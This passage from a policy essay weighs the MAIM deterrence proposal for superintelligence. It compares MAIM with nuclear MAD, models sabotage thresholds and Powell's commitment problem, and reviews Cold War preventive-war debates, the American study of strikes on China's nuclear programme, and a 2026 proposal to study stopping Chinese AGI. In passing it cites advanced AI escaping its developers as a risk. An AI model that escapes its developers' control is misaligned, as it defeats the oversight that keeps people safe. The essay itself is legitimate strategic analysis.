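| Visible attack | States can see missiles coming in time to react | Fails | Developers may hide or scatter their projects, and outsiders may misjudge the ones they can see |
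| Clear attribution | The victim knows whom to hit | Fails | AI could imitate another country's methods or attack with no clear operator |
| Surviving forces | Enough weapons would outlast a first strike | Uncertain | Nobody knows what future AI attacks could disable |
| Effective response | The enemy cannot intercept the retaliation | Uncertain | Developers could rebuild datacenters or move training elsewhere |
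| Secure control | Warheads are inert and do not launch themselves | Uncertain | Advanced AI might escape its developers |
| Shared understanding | Each side knows that the other conditions hold | Fails | Governments do not yet think in these terms |

A commenter who defends the paper says MAIM means that each side can sabotage the other's AI development, and that a country that loses a datacenter to sabotage can generally still sabotage someone else's. The commenter says critics who raise attribution and surviving forces have misread MAIM as "If your AI attacks me, my AI attacks you", and that their objections would make sense against that threat.

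Hendrycks and Khoja made a similar reply in September 2025. They regard the parallel with MAD as merely "pedagogical", so they say critics are wrong to judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation. A rival would disrupt a project because it saw an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack. They argue that attribution does not matter either, because a developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back whether or not it could identify the saboteur. They add that MAD has worked even though its assumptions, including rational leaders and secure second strikes, have been strained in practice.

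MAIM's proponents are right that it does not need retaliation, but their case on attribution is weaker. A saboteur that only wants a project to fail can stay anonymous. However, the proponents also say that early, mild attacks can warn a rival that it has crossed a line. This works only if the rival recognises the attack and knows roughly who ordered it. The original paper notes that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which helps hackers hide their work. A developer that blames a ruined run on a software bug will learn nothing about another government's limits. The saboteur could privately admit the attack, but it would then lose the deniability that made acting covertly fairly safe.

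Secure control also works differently under MAIM. Nuclear powers have to store finished weapons safely for decades, whereas MAIM is meant to keep anyone from finishing a system that might escape. That danger is part of the case for sabotage, and Wildeford and Delaney share the worry. On shared understanding, Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to catch up with the facts, and remark that MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They may be right, but until then one side could cross a line it did not know existed.

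Red lines and visibility remain problems for MAIM. It is also uncertain whether sabotage would succeed, and a regime that gives up retaliation depends heavily on sabotage working.

### Whether MAIM reverses the logic of MAD

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues in his 2026 essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that "MAIM inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD." He says nuclear peace held because neither side could launch a first strike and get away with it, whereas MAIM would institutionalise first strikes. He grants that both superpowers toyed with ways to escape MAD, but says their senior leaders always recognised that a large nuclear attack was futile.

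The difference in timing makes waiting riskier for a state that relies on sabotage. A state with a secure second strike that sees what might be incoming missiles can wait to find out whether they are real, because its submarines will still be able to retaliate the next day. With sabotage, Mazarr argues, a country that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could prevent them from striking at all. Rivals that understood this would have a reason to attack on thin evidence. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, had already warned that each side would study the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and that the outcome could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

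The word "inverts" overstates the case in one respect. Unlike a nuclear first strike, an attack on a datacenter's cooling system leaves the victim's missiles and submarines untouched, so the attacker cannot expect to escape retaliation by attacking first. That should make governments more careful about sabotage than about a nuclear strike they thought could disarm the enemy, but it does not relieve the pressure of a deadline.

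Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the pressure comes from the race for superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Russia, with its weak AI industry, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing the best models or disrupting their development. Rehman and his co-authors had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja say that description fits the bid for dominance and that sabotage would be self-defence.

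MAIM is also meant to do less than MAD. It has to hold off destabilising projects only for some years, until governments can check one another's compliance and move to a more stable arrangement.

This is a good answer to anyone who blames MAIM for dangers that the race would create anyway. But it weakens the original paper's claim that MAIM is stable, which the diagram supports by comparing MAIM to MAD. If the resemblance is only a teaching device, the decades without nuclear war are not evidence for MAIM, and its supporters have to show from the features of AI that threatened states would stay calm.

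Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, is closer to MAD in structure. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would disperse and defend their own so that an attack had little chance of success. He thinks they can safely do this because superintelligence will arrive through many small, uneven steps, with no single moment at which one country gains control of the others. If he is wrong about that, a promise not to interfere would leave the slower country with little protection.

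### How likely sabotage would have to be

In a critique of MAIM that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in April 2025, David Abecassis argues that sabotage would probably delay an AI project without ending it, and that a delay is not enough to deter a government that believes its survival or world dominance is at stake. To deter such a government, rivals would have to threaten other assets or general hostilities. That would turn deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment, with a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

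A worked illustration with invented numbers helps to test this. Suppose a state is considering a project that costs C whether or not it succeeds. Success is worth G. Rivals have a probability s of stopping the project, and if they stop it they also inflict an extra punishment P. Not building is worth zero. The expected value of building is then

(1 − s)G − C − sP.

The state does better to hold back when this is below zero, which means when

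s > (G − C) / (G + P).

Suppose G is 100 and C is 5. If rivals rely on denial alone, P is zero and they must be able to stop the project more than 95 percent of the time. If they add a punishment of 100, equal to the prize, that threshold falls to 47.5 percent.

| Case | G | C | P | s must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial alone | 100 | 5 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Moderate punishment | 100 | 5 | 30 | 0.73 |
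| Punishment as large as the prize | 100 | 5 | 100 | 0.475 |
| Denial alone, with a cheap restart | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Denial alone, with an expensive project | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Denial alone, when the rival would otherwise win | 200 | 5 | 0 | 0.975 |
| Large punishment, when the rival would otherwise win | 200 | 5 | 100 | 0.65 |

Denial has to be so reliable because the state values winning at twenty times what it gives up by trying, so even a one-in-twenty chance of success is enough to justify the attempt. The requirement is stricter if the state expects its rival to build superintelligence if it does not do so itself. If it values that outcome at −100, the gap between winning and losing is 200.

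The milder forms of MAIM can deter only if there is very little doubt that sabotage would work. MAD never had to be this reliable, because nuclear retaliation follows an attack whether or not the attack achieved its aim, and the harm can be enormous. If a first strike gains 95 after costs and retaliation would cost 10,000, the attacker should hold back whenever the chance of retaliation is above about 1 percent. This is why Brodie thought a good chance of retaliation would be enough, and why American deterrence could survive a great deal of doubt about how many bombers would get through.

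The illustration supports the first half of Abecassis's argument. He notes that developers monitor training closely and can return to the last good copy of a model after an attack. A restart is cheaper than a new project, which raises the required success rate to 99 percent in the example. Mazarr doubts that rivals could get close to that rate, because he thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The commenter who defends the paper thinks there are few frontier datacenters and that their security is terrible. Past attacks on nuclear programmes offer evidence about which view is more realistic.

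Delaney roughly estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China did expect this, he thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI development by at least six months through sabotage. The combined probability is 42 percent, which is below both of the main thresholds in the example, even though delaying the project by six months is much easier than stopping it. Delaney then allows a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down, which lowers his estimate for the whole MAIM forecast to about 25 percent.

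Punishment greatly lowers the required success rate, but it also raises the stakes for the state that makes the threat. Suppose the rival thinks the project has a 50 percent chance of succeeding without sabotage, would lose 100 if it succeeded, and expects sabotage to work 60 percent of the time. Attacking then reduces its expected loss by 30. If it would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, it should attack only when it puts the chance of starting one below 3 percent. A builder who doubts that the rival is so confident may ignore the threat. This example doesn't estimate how likely an attack on an AI project would be to lead to war, but it illustrates why Abecassis worries about that risk.

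His dilemma leaves out intermediate punishments. A punishment of 30 could represent a long embargo on chips, or the loss of datacenters that also run ordinary commercial services. It would reduce the required success rate from 95 to 73 percent without any threat of war. Attackers might still find 73 percent hard to achieve, but it is not an absurd requirement.

Abecassis also says, in MAIM's favour, that leaders often dislike risk and may refuse a gamble that looks good on average. This helps less when denial is the only threat, because the builder has only the project to lose. Leaders who count a loss twice as heavily as a gain would still build unless the chance of failure were above about 90 percent. With a punishment of 100, that threshold would fall to about 31 percent. Fear of losing control could matter more. A builder who saw a 30 percent chance of losing control, and thought it would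 be as bad as success was good, would value the finished system at only 40. Denial would then deter the builder at an 87.5 percent chance of failure.

Hendrycks and Khoja quote a further objection from Rehman and colleagues, that a state would lose "essentially the same" by giving up a programme as by having it sabotaged. In the illustration, this describes a state that has already spent its money. Its remaining cost is zero, so without punishment, sabotage would need a 100 percent success rate to deter it. At any lower rate, the state may as well carry on in the hope that the sabotage fails.

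The objection holds for a project with no other use. But a government that stopped short of a fully autonomous intelligence recursion could keep its datacenters and staff, and its companies could go on selling AI services. If an attack would destroy some of this, the government would lose more from sabotage than from stopping. With a remaining cost of zero and other losses worth 30, sabotage must succeed 77 percent of the time to deter. Covert attacks that only spoil a training run, the gentlest form of sabotage, would cause few such losses, so they would deter the least.

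Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that insists on racing. Rivals could aim their threats at the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, and push the state towards safer ones. The state would also have to divert money from research to protection. In the illustration, a higher cost makes deterrence easier if sabotage remains as likely to work, but the state would buy protection to make it less likely to work. If spending 20 instead of 5 cut the rivals' chance of success from 90 to 50 percent, the expected value of building would rise from 5 to 30 despite the extra spending.

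Their other argument, that protection takes time to build and rivals can watch it going up, is more convincing. A state that buried its datacenters and refused all inspections would reveal a bid for dominance, and its rivals could decide what to do before it finished building.

### When both sides can sabotage

The calculation so far treats the chance of sabotage as fixed, but rivals decide whether to attack, and the builder may be sabotaging them too. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games in which each country responds to the other.

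Root begins with a one-round prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. To illustrate with invented payoffs, suppose each country gets 3 if neither sabotages the other and 2 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 1. Each country then does better by committing sabotage, whether its rival is peaceful (4 instead of 3) or hostile (2 instead of 1), so both do it and get 2 each. Root likewise finds that cooperation would produce the most economic growth but that the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

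An earlier study that RAND publicised in December 2025 used the prisoner's dilemma to model the choice between racing to develop artificial general intelligence, the tempting selfish move, and cooperating to manage its risks. Root's version fits MAIM better because sabotage is one of the options.

Root's result supports the claim by Hendrycks and his co-authors that states have strong reasons to sabotage one another. It is less encouraging about deterrence, because both sides in his opening game carry out sabotage instead of being held back by the threat of it. Abecassis has seen something similar in tabletop exercises, where people play governments in an imagined crisis. The players for the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret and kept developing AI, but more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which hacking or even missile strikes halted AI development,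 though he cautions that the sample is small.

Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds of play, and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes competition and instability worse. This is surprising for repeated play, which often helps players in a prisoner's dilemma cooperate because a player who cheats can expect punishment in a later round. But punishment requires a victim who can still respond, and a breakthrough that gave one country lasting control would remove that ability. Nuclear rivals with secure second strikes could count on being able to retaliate.

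These results depend on the payoffs that Root assigns, and they cannot establish that governments see the race in those terms. His last model changes the payoffs by adding dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, and AI whose goals conflict with those of its developers. Cooperation on nonproliferation then becomes possible. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect rivals to end up cooperating, but they think the threat of sabotage will lead rivals to negotiate, whereas in Root's model the shared danger could do so.

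## Preventive nuclear war: proposed, studied and rejected

Hendrycks and his co-authors cite two episodes from the early nuclear age as signs of what people will consider when a rival is close to a decisive weapon. The philosopher Bertrand Russell called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials studied attacks on China's nuclear programme before it had produced a bomb. Both episodes are real and neither led to an attack, but Russell's call was conditional, which matters for the comparison with MAIM.

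### What Russell proposed

Russell, who went to prison in 1918 for his writing against the First World War, believed that only a world government with sole control of atomic weapons could prevent a war in which both sides used them. He thought the American monopoly gave the West a few years to create that government. In September 1945 he told a friend, Gamel Brenan, that only an American war on Russia within two years could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it.

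The next month he came close to advocating it. In *Humanity's Last Chance*, a magazine article, he proposed a confederation of states that would control the bomb and invite the Soviet Union to join. If Moscow refused after having time to consider, he believed war would be justified, and "a casus belli would not be difficult to find." In a 1946 essay he wanted the West to press the Soviet Union into an international government "even to the extent of risking war", and was fairly sure it would give way. He repeated the idea in a London speech in December 1947, arguing that a strong alliance should tell the Soviet Union to join or face war. If war came soon enough, he argued, the world might survive it and end up with a single government.

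By 1948 Russell was less hopeful. In May he wrote to Walter Marseille, an American correspondent, that he did not expect the Soviet leaders to yield without a war. He thought the Red Army would overrun Western Europe and do damage that no reconquest could repair. "Even at such a price," he wrote, "I think war would be worth while." In November newspapers reported that he had urged immediate war in a talk at Westminster School. He denied it in a letter to *The Times*, saying he had urged the democracies to be ready to use force and to make this clear to Moscow.

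Russell's later accounts conflict. In 1953 he dismissed the story that he had supported preventive war as a Communist invention. In 1959, when the BBC interviewer John Freeman asked him about it, he called it "entirely true". He said he had wanted to put great pressure on the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan, and had thought war might be necessary if it kept refusing. He had expected the threat to work, but added that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called."

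Ray Perkins's *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (1994) and David Blitz's *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* (2002) both read Russell as recommending a conditional threat of war to obtain international control, not an unprovoked attack. The philosopher Douglas Lackey disputed Perkins's account in the same journal. Russell's public statements from 1945 to 1947, when he expected Moscow to back down, favour Perkins and Blitz. The letter to Marseille is harder to read that way, because Russell expected Moscow to reject the ultimatum and still wanted to issue it, which is close to wanting the war.

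Russell's condition makes his proposal a better precedent for MAIM than a simple call for strikes would be. He wanted to tie the threat of force to a demand the other side could meet. Like Hendrycks and his co-authors, he hoped the threat would make force unnecessary. But Russell held no office, and no government delivered his ultimatum, so his proposal cannot show whether such a threat would have worked. He also wanted the country that had the bomb to threaten one that did not, whereas under MAIM the state that is falling behind threatens the leader.

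### The debate in Washington, 1945 to 1955

Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, proposed something even closer to a maiming attack. In a memorandum of January 1946, he wrote that if Americans were ruthlessly realistic, they would let no country outside a firm alliance make atomic weapons. If such a country started to, the United States would "destroy its capacity to make them" before the country became dangerous. Groves meant destroying weapons plants, not Soviet society. The Truman administration tried the Baruch Plan instead, and did not take up his suggestion when that plan failed.

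The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 revived the question of preventive war. In April 1950 a group of State and Defense Department officials led by Paul Nitze completed NSC-68, a review of American strategy for the National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and military policy. They expected the Soviet Union to be capable of a devastating surprise atomic attack by about 1954. NSC-68 compared four courses: continuing existing policy, withdrawing to the Western Hemisphere, going to war soon, and building up Western strength much faster.

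Nitze's group rejected war for practical and moral reasons. They estimated that an American atomic attack would not make the Soviet government surrender, and that Soviet forces could still dominate most or all of Eurasia. They thought a surprise attack would be "repugnant to many Americans", that responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive", and that even victory would do little to settle the contest of ideas with communism. They recommended the build-up instead. But they did not rule out pre-emption, and wanted American forces ready to strike if a Soviet attack was already on its way, before it landed.

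In the summer of 1950, with American troops fighting in Korea, two officials publicly argued for preventive war. Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, told an audience in Boston on 25 August that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. Americans would then, he said, be the first "aggressors for peace". The State Department disowned the speech and Harry Truman rebuked him, though Matthews kept his post for almost another year. Major General Orvil Anderson, who headed the Air War College in Alabama, then told a local newspaper, "I can break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week." He said he needed only the order, and that he believed he could explain to Christ that he had saved civilisation. The Air Force suspended him at once. On 1 September Truman told the country by radio, "We do not believe in aggressive or preventive war."

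In August 1953, Dwight Eisenhower's first year as president, the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device. On 8 September Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the United States would have to be ready at every moment to do more harm than it suffered. If this went on indefinitely, he wrote, the expense might drive the country to war or into some kind of dictatorship. He thought Americans might then have to ask whether their duty to future generations required them to start the war "at the most propitious moment that we could designate."

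Eisenhower was considering a possibility and did not order preparations for it. A study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff went further. At a briefing in the spring of 1954, it proposed that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a real menace, according to David Alan Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983). General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, called the idea "contrary to every principle upon which our Nation had been founded".

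Eisenhower had rejected preventive war by that August. He told reporters that it was impossible because it would leave several cities in ruins and many thousands dead, and that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed it. In private, he had also asked his officers what the United States would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok starving and without a government. His administration's basic security policy, drafted in late 1954 and adopted as NSC 5501 in January 1955, said that the United States and its allies must "reject the concept of preventive war or acts intended to provoke war". Like Truman, he kept open the option of striking first if a Soviet attack was imminent.

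Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) showed that worry about losing the American nuclear lead extended well beyond the few hotheads to whom historians had once attributed talk of preventive war. Serious people in the government discussed using the lead before it disappeared. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that preventive war was contemplated, and Trachtenberg's evidence supports this. But Truman and Eisenhower, presidents of different parties, both understood why a shrinking lead made the idea tempting and rejected it while the lead was still large.

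### China's bomb, 1961 to 1964

A plan to hit particular nuclear sites is much closer to MAIM than a plan to destroy the Soviet Union is. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson used declassified files to reconstruct the American debate about attacking China's nuclear program. They found that John F. Kennedy and his advisers took the idea more seriously than former officials later admitted.

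Kennedy regarded a Chinese bomb as close to intolerable. In 1961 a State Department official suggested helping India to explode one first, so that China would gain less prestige, but the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, refused. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed ways to persuade or compel China to accept a nuclear test ban. The list ran from diplomatic pressure through infiltration, sabotage and a naval blockade to conventional air raids on nuclear plants, and included using a tactical nuclear weapon on a selected target. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends a similar escalation ladder for AI, but the Joint Chiefs wrote theirs in secret and China never saw it.

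Kennedy then approached Moscow, which had fallen out with Beijing. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, his negotiator at the test ban talks, to sound out Nikita Khrushchev about limiting the Chinese programme and about his "willingness either to take Soviet action or to accept US action". Khrushchev showed no interest and played down the danger. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, came to Washington with ideas for raids on the mainland. The talks turned to dropping 300 to 500 commandos near Chinese nuclear sites, though Kennedy wondered whether the aircraft carrying them would get through.

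Robert Johnson of the State Department's Policy Planning Council made the most thorough case against attacking. In April 1964 he considered an open American air raid, bombing by Taiwan, sabotage by agents already in China, and an air drop of Taiwanese saboteurs. He doubted that American intelligence had found every important site, so an attack might miss some. China might test a bomb soon afterwards, leaving the United States to explain an incomplete attack. Even a successful raid would probably only delay China's nuclear program.

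He also concluded that the Chinese bomb would matter less than people feared. The United States would keep an overwhelming nuclear advantage, so China would have good reason to be careful, and a small arsenal would not change the real balance of power in Asia. He thought the stakes did not justify high military risks or great political damage. If the United States did act, he thought the best occasion would be in response to major Chinese aggression.

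Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers reached much the same conclusion on 15 September 1964. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, recorded that they opposed "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action" and would rather let China test a nuclear weapon than take such action. If the United States found itself fighting China for other reasons, they would closely consider attacking Chinese nuclear sites. They were also willing to discuss joint preventive action with the Soviet Union. Ten days later, Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who replied that his government already took a Chinese nuclear capability for granted.

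China exploded its first bomb on 16 October. It used uranium, but American analysts had expected plutonium because they took a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. The uranium came from a plant at Lanzhou that they did not think was ready. A raid on Baotou would probably not have stopped the first bomb, so Robert Johnson's doubts about the intelligence were well founded.

In 1969, during border fighting with China, the Soviet Union considered the same step. A Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear installations. The Nixon administration did not encourage an attack, and the Soviet Union did not launch one.

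### The reasons for restraint applied to AI

American leaders held back for several reasons, some of which would be much weaker in a dispute over AI.

| Reason for restraint | Case | Would it hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| The attack would not bring victory, and Soviet armies could take Western Europe | Soviet Union | Only partly, since sabotage aims to stop a project and does not need to defeat a country |
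| Soviet bombers might destroy American cities | Soviet Union, increasingly from 1953 | Yes for missile strikes, since China and the United States can both retaliate with nuclear weapons; less clearly for covert sabotage |
| Nobody knew what to do with a ruined Soviet Union | Soviet Union | No |
| Americans and their allies would condemn an unprovoked attack | Both | Less strongly, since an attack on a power supply might kill few people |
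| Intelligence might have missed important sites, and China could rebuild | China | Probably, if the developer has hidden sites or spare copies of its models |
| A Chinese bomb would change little | China | Only if leaders doubt that superintelligence would bring a strategic monopoly |
| The other superpower would not help | China | Less relevant, since the two leading AI powers would be each other's targets |

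The belief that a Chinese bomb would change little matters most. In early 1963 Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb intolerable, but by September 1964 Johnson's advisers had decided they could accept one. China had come closer to a bomb in the meantime, so the difference lay mainly in how officials judged the consequences. A government that expected superintelligence to leave it at a rival's mercy could not reach the same conclusion. But a government unsure of what superintelligence will do might well persuade itself to wait, as the Americans did, because waiting has no immediate downside.

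These precedents also fit MAIM poorly because the attacker would have been the stronger side. Groves, Matthews, Anderson and the planners of 1963 all wanted to keep a weaker rival from catching up. The United States had the bombers to try it and, at least at first, little reason to fear retaliation on its own territory. Under MAIM, a state that is losing the race would attack the one that is winning.

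### Powell's commitment problem

Robert Powell, a political scientist at Berkeley, offered an explanation in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) for why a state might fight a destructive war over power that a rival does not yet have, even when a deal could spare both sides the losses. The rising state can promise to be generous later, but the declining state knows that its rival will have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger. Better intelligence would not solve this problem, because the bargaining in Powell's model can collapse into war even when each side has complete information about the other, as Patell and Guest point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026).

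Suppose everything in dispute is worth 100. If the two states fight today, the declining state can expect to get 50 and the rising state 40, and the war destroys the other 10. By next year the rising state will be strong enough to get 80 by fighting. It will then accept no settlement worth less than 80, which leaves the declining state at most 20. The declining state therefore attacks now, while it can still expect 50.

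If the two states agreed to split the 100 equally and never fight, the declining state would still have its 50, and the rising state would have 50 instead of the 40 that war would bring. But next year the rising state could break the agreement and demand 80.

In general, call the total B and the value of fighting now W<sub>D</sub> for the declining state and W<sub>R</sub> for the rising one. Call the value of fighting later for the rising state W′<sub>R</sub>. Leaving out the discount that Powell applies to future gains, the declining state prefers war when

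W<sub>D</sub> > B − W′<sub>R</sub>,

which rearranges to

W′<sub>R</sub> − W<sub>R</sub> > B − W<sub>D</sub> − W<sub>R</sub>.

War becomes possible when the rising state's expected gain in power is greater than what the two states together would lose by fighting.

Now suppose the shift of 40 has only a 20 percent chance. The expected gain is 8, less than the saving of 10. The rising state can expect 48 from a later war, which leaves up to 52 for the declining state. That is slightly more than the 50 the declining state could win today, so peace becomes the better choice.

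| Case | Expected gain of the rising state | Saved by not fighting | Most the declining state can keep in peace | What it gets from war now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of 40 is certain | 40 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Shift of 40 has a 20 percent chance | 8 | 10 | 52 | 50 |
| Shift of 40 is certain, but war is ruinous | 40 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

With a saving of 10, the declining state should attack once it thinks the shift is more than 25 percent likely. The last row, in which war would leave each side with only 20, roughly represents two nuclear powers. They can accept a very large shift because a war would do them so much more harm.

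The risk of war also depends on how fast power shifts. If the same 40 points arrived in ten steps of 4, with time to renegotiate after each, no single step would exceed the saving of 10, and the rising state could keep making concessions large enough to prevent an attack. In Powell's terms, the gradual progress that Mazarr expects would favour peace, while an intelligence recursion would favour war.

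Powell's condition also helps to explain the nuclear cases. In 1964 Robert Johnson expected a Chinese bomb to shift the balance of power very little, so there was little to gain from an attack. The shift that Nitze's group feared in 1950 was much larger, but so was the likely harm from a war that might hand Western Europe to the Red Army. The model leaves out the moral objections that Truman and Ridgway raised, which may have mattered as much as the expected gains and losses.

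Patell and Guest use a related rule to model a United States that has promised not to use a decisive AI advantage to destroy its rivals. In their model, a rival should still attack if p exceeds c/V, where p is the chance that American leaders turn aggressive once they have the advantage, V is what the rival would lose if they did, and c is what it would lose by going to war now. If V is 100 and c is 30, the threshold is 30 percent. If c is 90, the rival should wait unless it puts the chance of American aggression above 90 percent.

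They add that rivals would be unsure whether AI can give any state a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether it would use that advantage to dominate them. In an invented example, a government that gave each of these a 50 percent chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would put the chance of the worst outcome at 12.5 percent, well short of justifying a war whose harm is set at 30. A government that gave each a 90 percent chance would reach 73 percent, which could easily justify the war. A modest change in what leaders believe about AI could therefore greatly change the risk of war.

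### How likely an attack over AI would be

Applying Patell and Guest's rule requires an estimate of what leaders would believe. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) tried to work out when a race for AGI would push leaders towards a preventive attack. RAND later published the work as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

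Their four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes in his newsletter, overlap with Powell's terms:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, including its size and speed
- how well an attack or another preventive measure would work
- what it would cost
- whether leaders believe that conflict with the rival, or extreme demands from it, will come anyway.

Powell's calculation does not include the last of these as a separate factor, but it mattered in the Cold War. Russell expected a war sooner or later, which made an early one look better. Eisenhower did not accept that war was inevitable, so he could treat the long contest as a burden to manage.

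Burdette and Demelash analysed three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Pressure for an attack would be greatest if leaders expected AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also thought the change would be fast and the first country's lead would last. They would also have to believe that force could prevent this without starting a general war. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that people who advise governments may make an attack more likely by persuading leaders that AI will transform the world.

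Burdette and Demelash also found that a state was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Their variables may explain why. A state that already had AGI would know from experience what the technology could do, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to rely on a forecast. The state with AGI might also expect its new capabilities to make an attack easier and more effective. The nuclear record fits this finding, since the Americans who proposed preventive war were defending a monopoly or a large lead. The finding is awkward for MAIM, which depends on attacks to prevent a monopoly being likely enough to deter.

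Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that MAIM needs only a credible threat of sabotage, which may stop far short of war. Burdette and Demelash's low estimate for war does not rule out a cyberattack on a datacenter, and the Joint Chiefs' 1963 list also included covert action. But the more a government relies on covert methods because it fears war, the weaker the extreme proposals of the 1940s and 1950s are as precedents for its threat.

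*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) gives more weight to the danger, arguing that a government defending its national security might rationally strike first in a race to superintelligence. It cites a war game in which players in second place regularly ended up in direct military conflict. In the exercises that Abecassis describes, by contrast, players mostly kept to secret sabotage. The results of such games depend heavily on what the organisers tell players AI can do. Players who are told that superintelligence will decide everything don't face the doubt that held real officials back.

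Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take a middle position in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They note that states which feared a rival's decisive advantage have started preventive wars before, but find it hard to imagine China or the United States doing so against a nuclear power engaged in "ostensibly harmless activity". Policymakers who have never dealt with superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and nobody knows whether cyberattacks could end a rival's programme. This could change if there were clear evidence that the other side's leading AI systems were going through an intelligence explosion. The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again to prevent a decisive shift in power. They also worry that an AI race would make war more likely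 in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

The Cuban missile crisis is a useful addition to the precedents that Hendrycks and his co-authors cite, because Kennedy made a threat and Khrushchev withdrew the missiles. But Kennedy also made concessions, including a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. And he could show the world photographs of finished weapons 90 miles from Florida, while a government that demanded an end to a training run would have much less evidence to show.

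Leaders' beliefs about AI could matter more than its actual capabilities. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, James Fearon argues that AGI would not give any state a reliable way to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. Defenders could use decoys, vary their routines at random and find other ways to deliver their weapons, while an attacker could never test its plan under real conditions. If he is right, the shift in Powell's model is much smaller than the proponents of MAIM fear. Karl Mueller replies in the same volume that a leader who wrongly believes a rival is about to gain the ability to disarm nuclear powers may attack anyway.

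### The 2026 proposal to study stopping China

In August 2026 the subject moved from academic papers to advice for the American government, when the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration. Among the report's nine recommendations, Stokes asks the United States to "conduct a scenario exercise" to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He also wants the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops AGI first.

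The recommendation asks officials to do roughly what Robert Johnson did in 1964: work through the possible actions and find out when, if ever, they would make sense. It does not call for an attack, but the press concentrated on the most extreme possibility, strikes on the datacenters that train and run Chinese AI, perhaps before China had achieved AGI. Futurism, a technology news site, quoted Stokes as writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions" and that bombing "would cross a major threshold" in relations with China. A reader on a discussion forum searched the report for these sentences and could not find them, so their origin remains unconfirmed. Futurism ran them together with a remark about policymakers learning to work backwards from the technology, which Stokes made at an online event the following week. There he also urged the Pentagon and the National Security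 Agency to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, quickly criticised the proposal. He said that attacking datacenters because of how China might use them one day would be the height of recklessness and could start a war between nuclear powers. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents and hazards, classed the proposal as a hazard and described it as widely criticised. However, an AI system wrote the entry's text, so the entry is weak evidence of how widespread the criticism was.

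Stokes wants officials to study a situation close to the one that MAIM describes. Stokes's report is better evidence for the forecast than anything Russell said, because it concerns AI and expects a state that is behind in the race to act. But the proposed exercise would only be a study, and after its studies of China's bomb, the United States decided to let the test go ahead.

The report's own analysis also weakens the case for a strike. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, and might fail. If that is right, an American president could reason about Chinese AGI much as Lyndon Johnson's advisers reasoned about the Chinese bomb. Stokes also warns that the arrival of AGI may not be a single event or visible to outsiders. A Chinese nuclear test, by contrast, was a single event that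 Johnson's advisers could expect to detect.

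## Attacks on nuclear programmes that were carried out, and what they achieved

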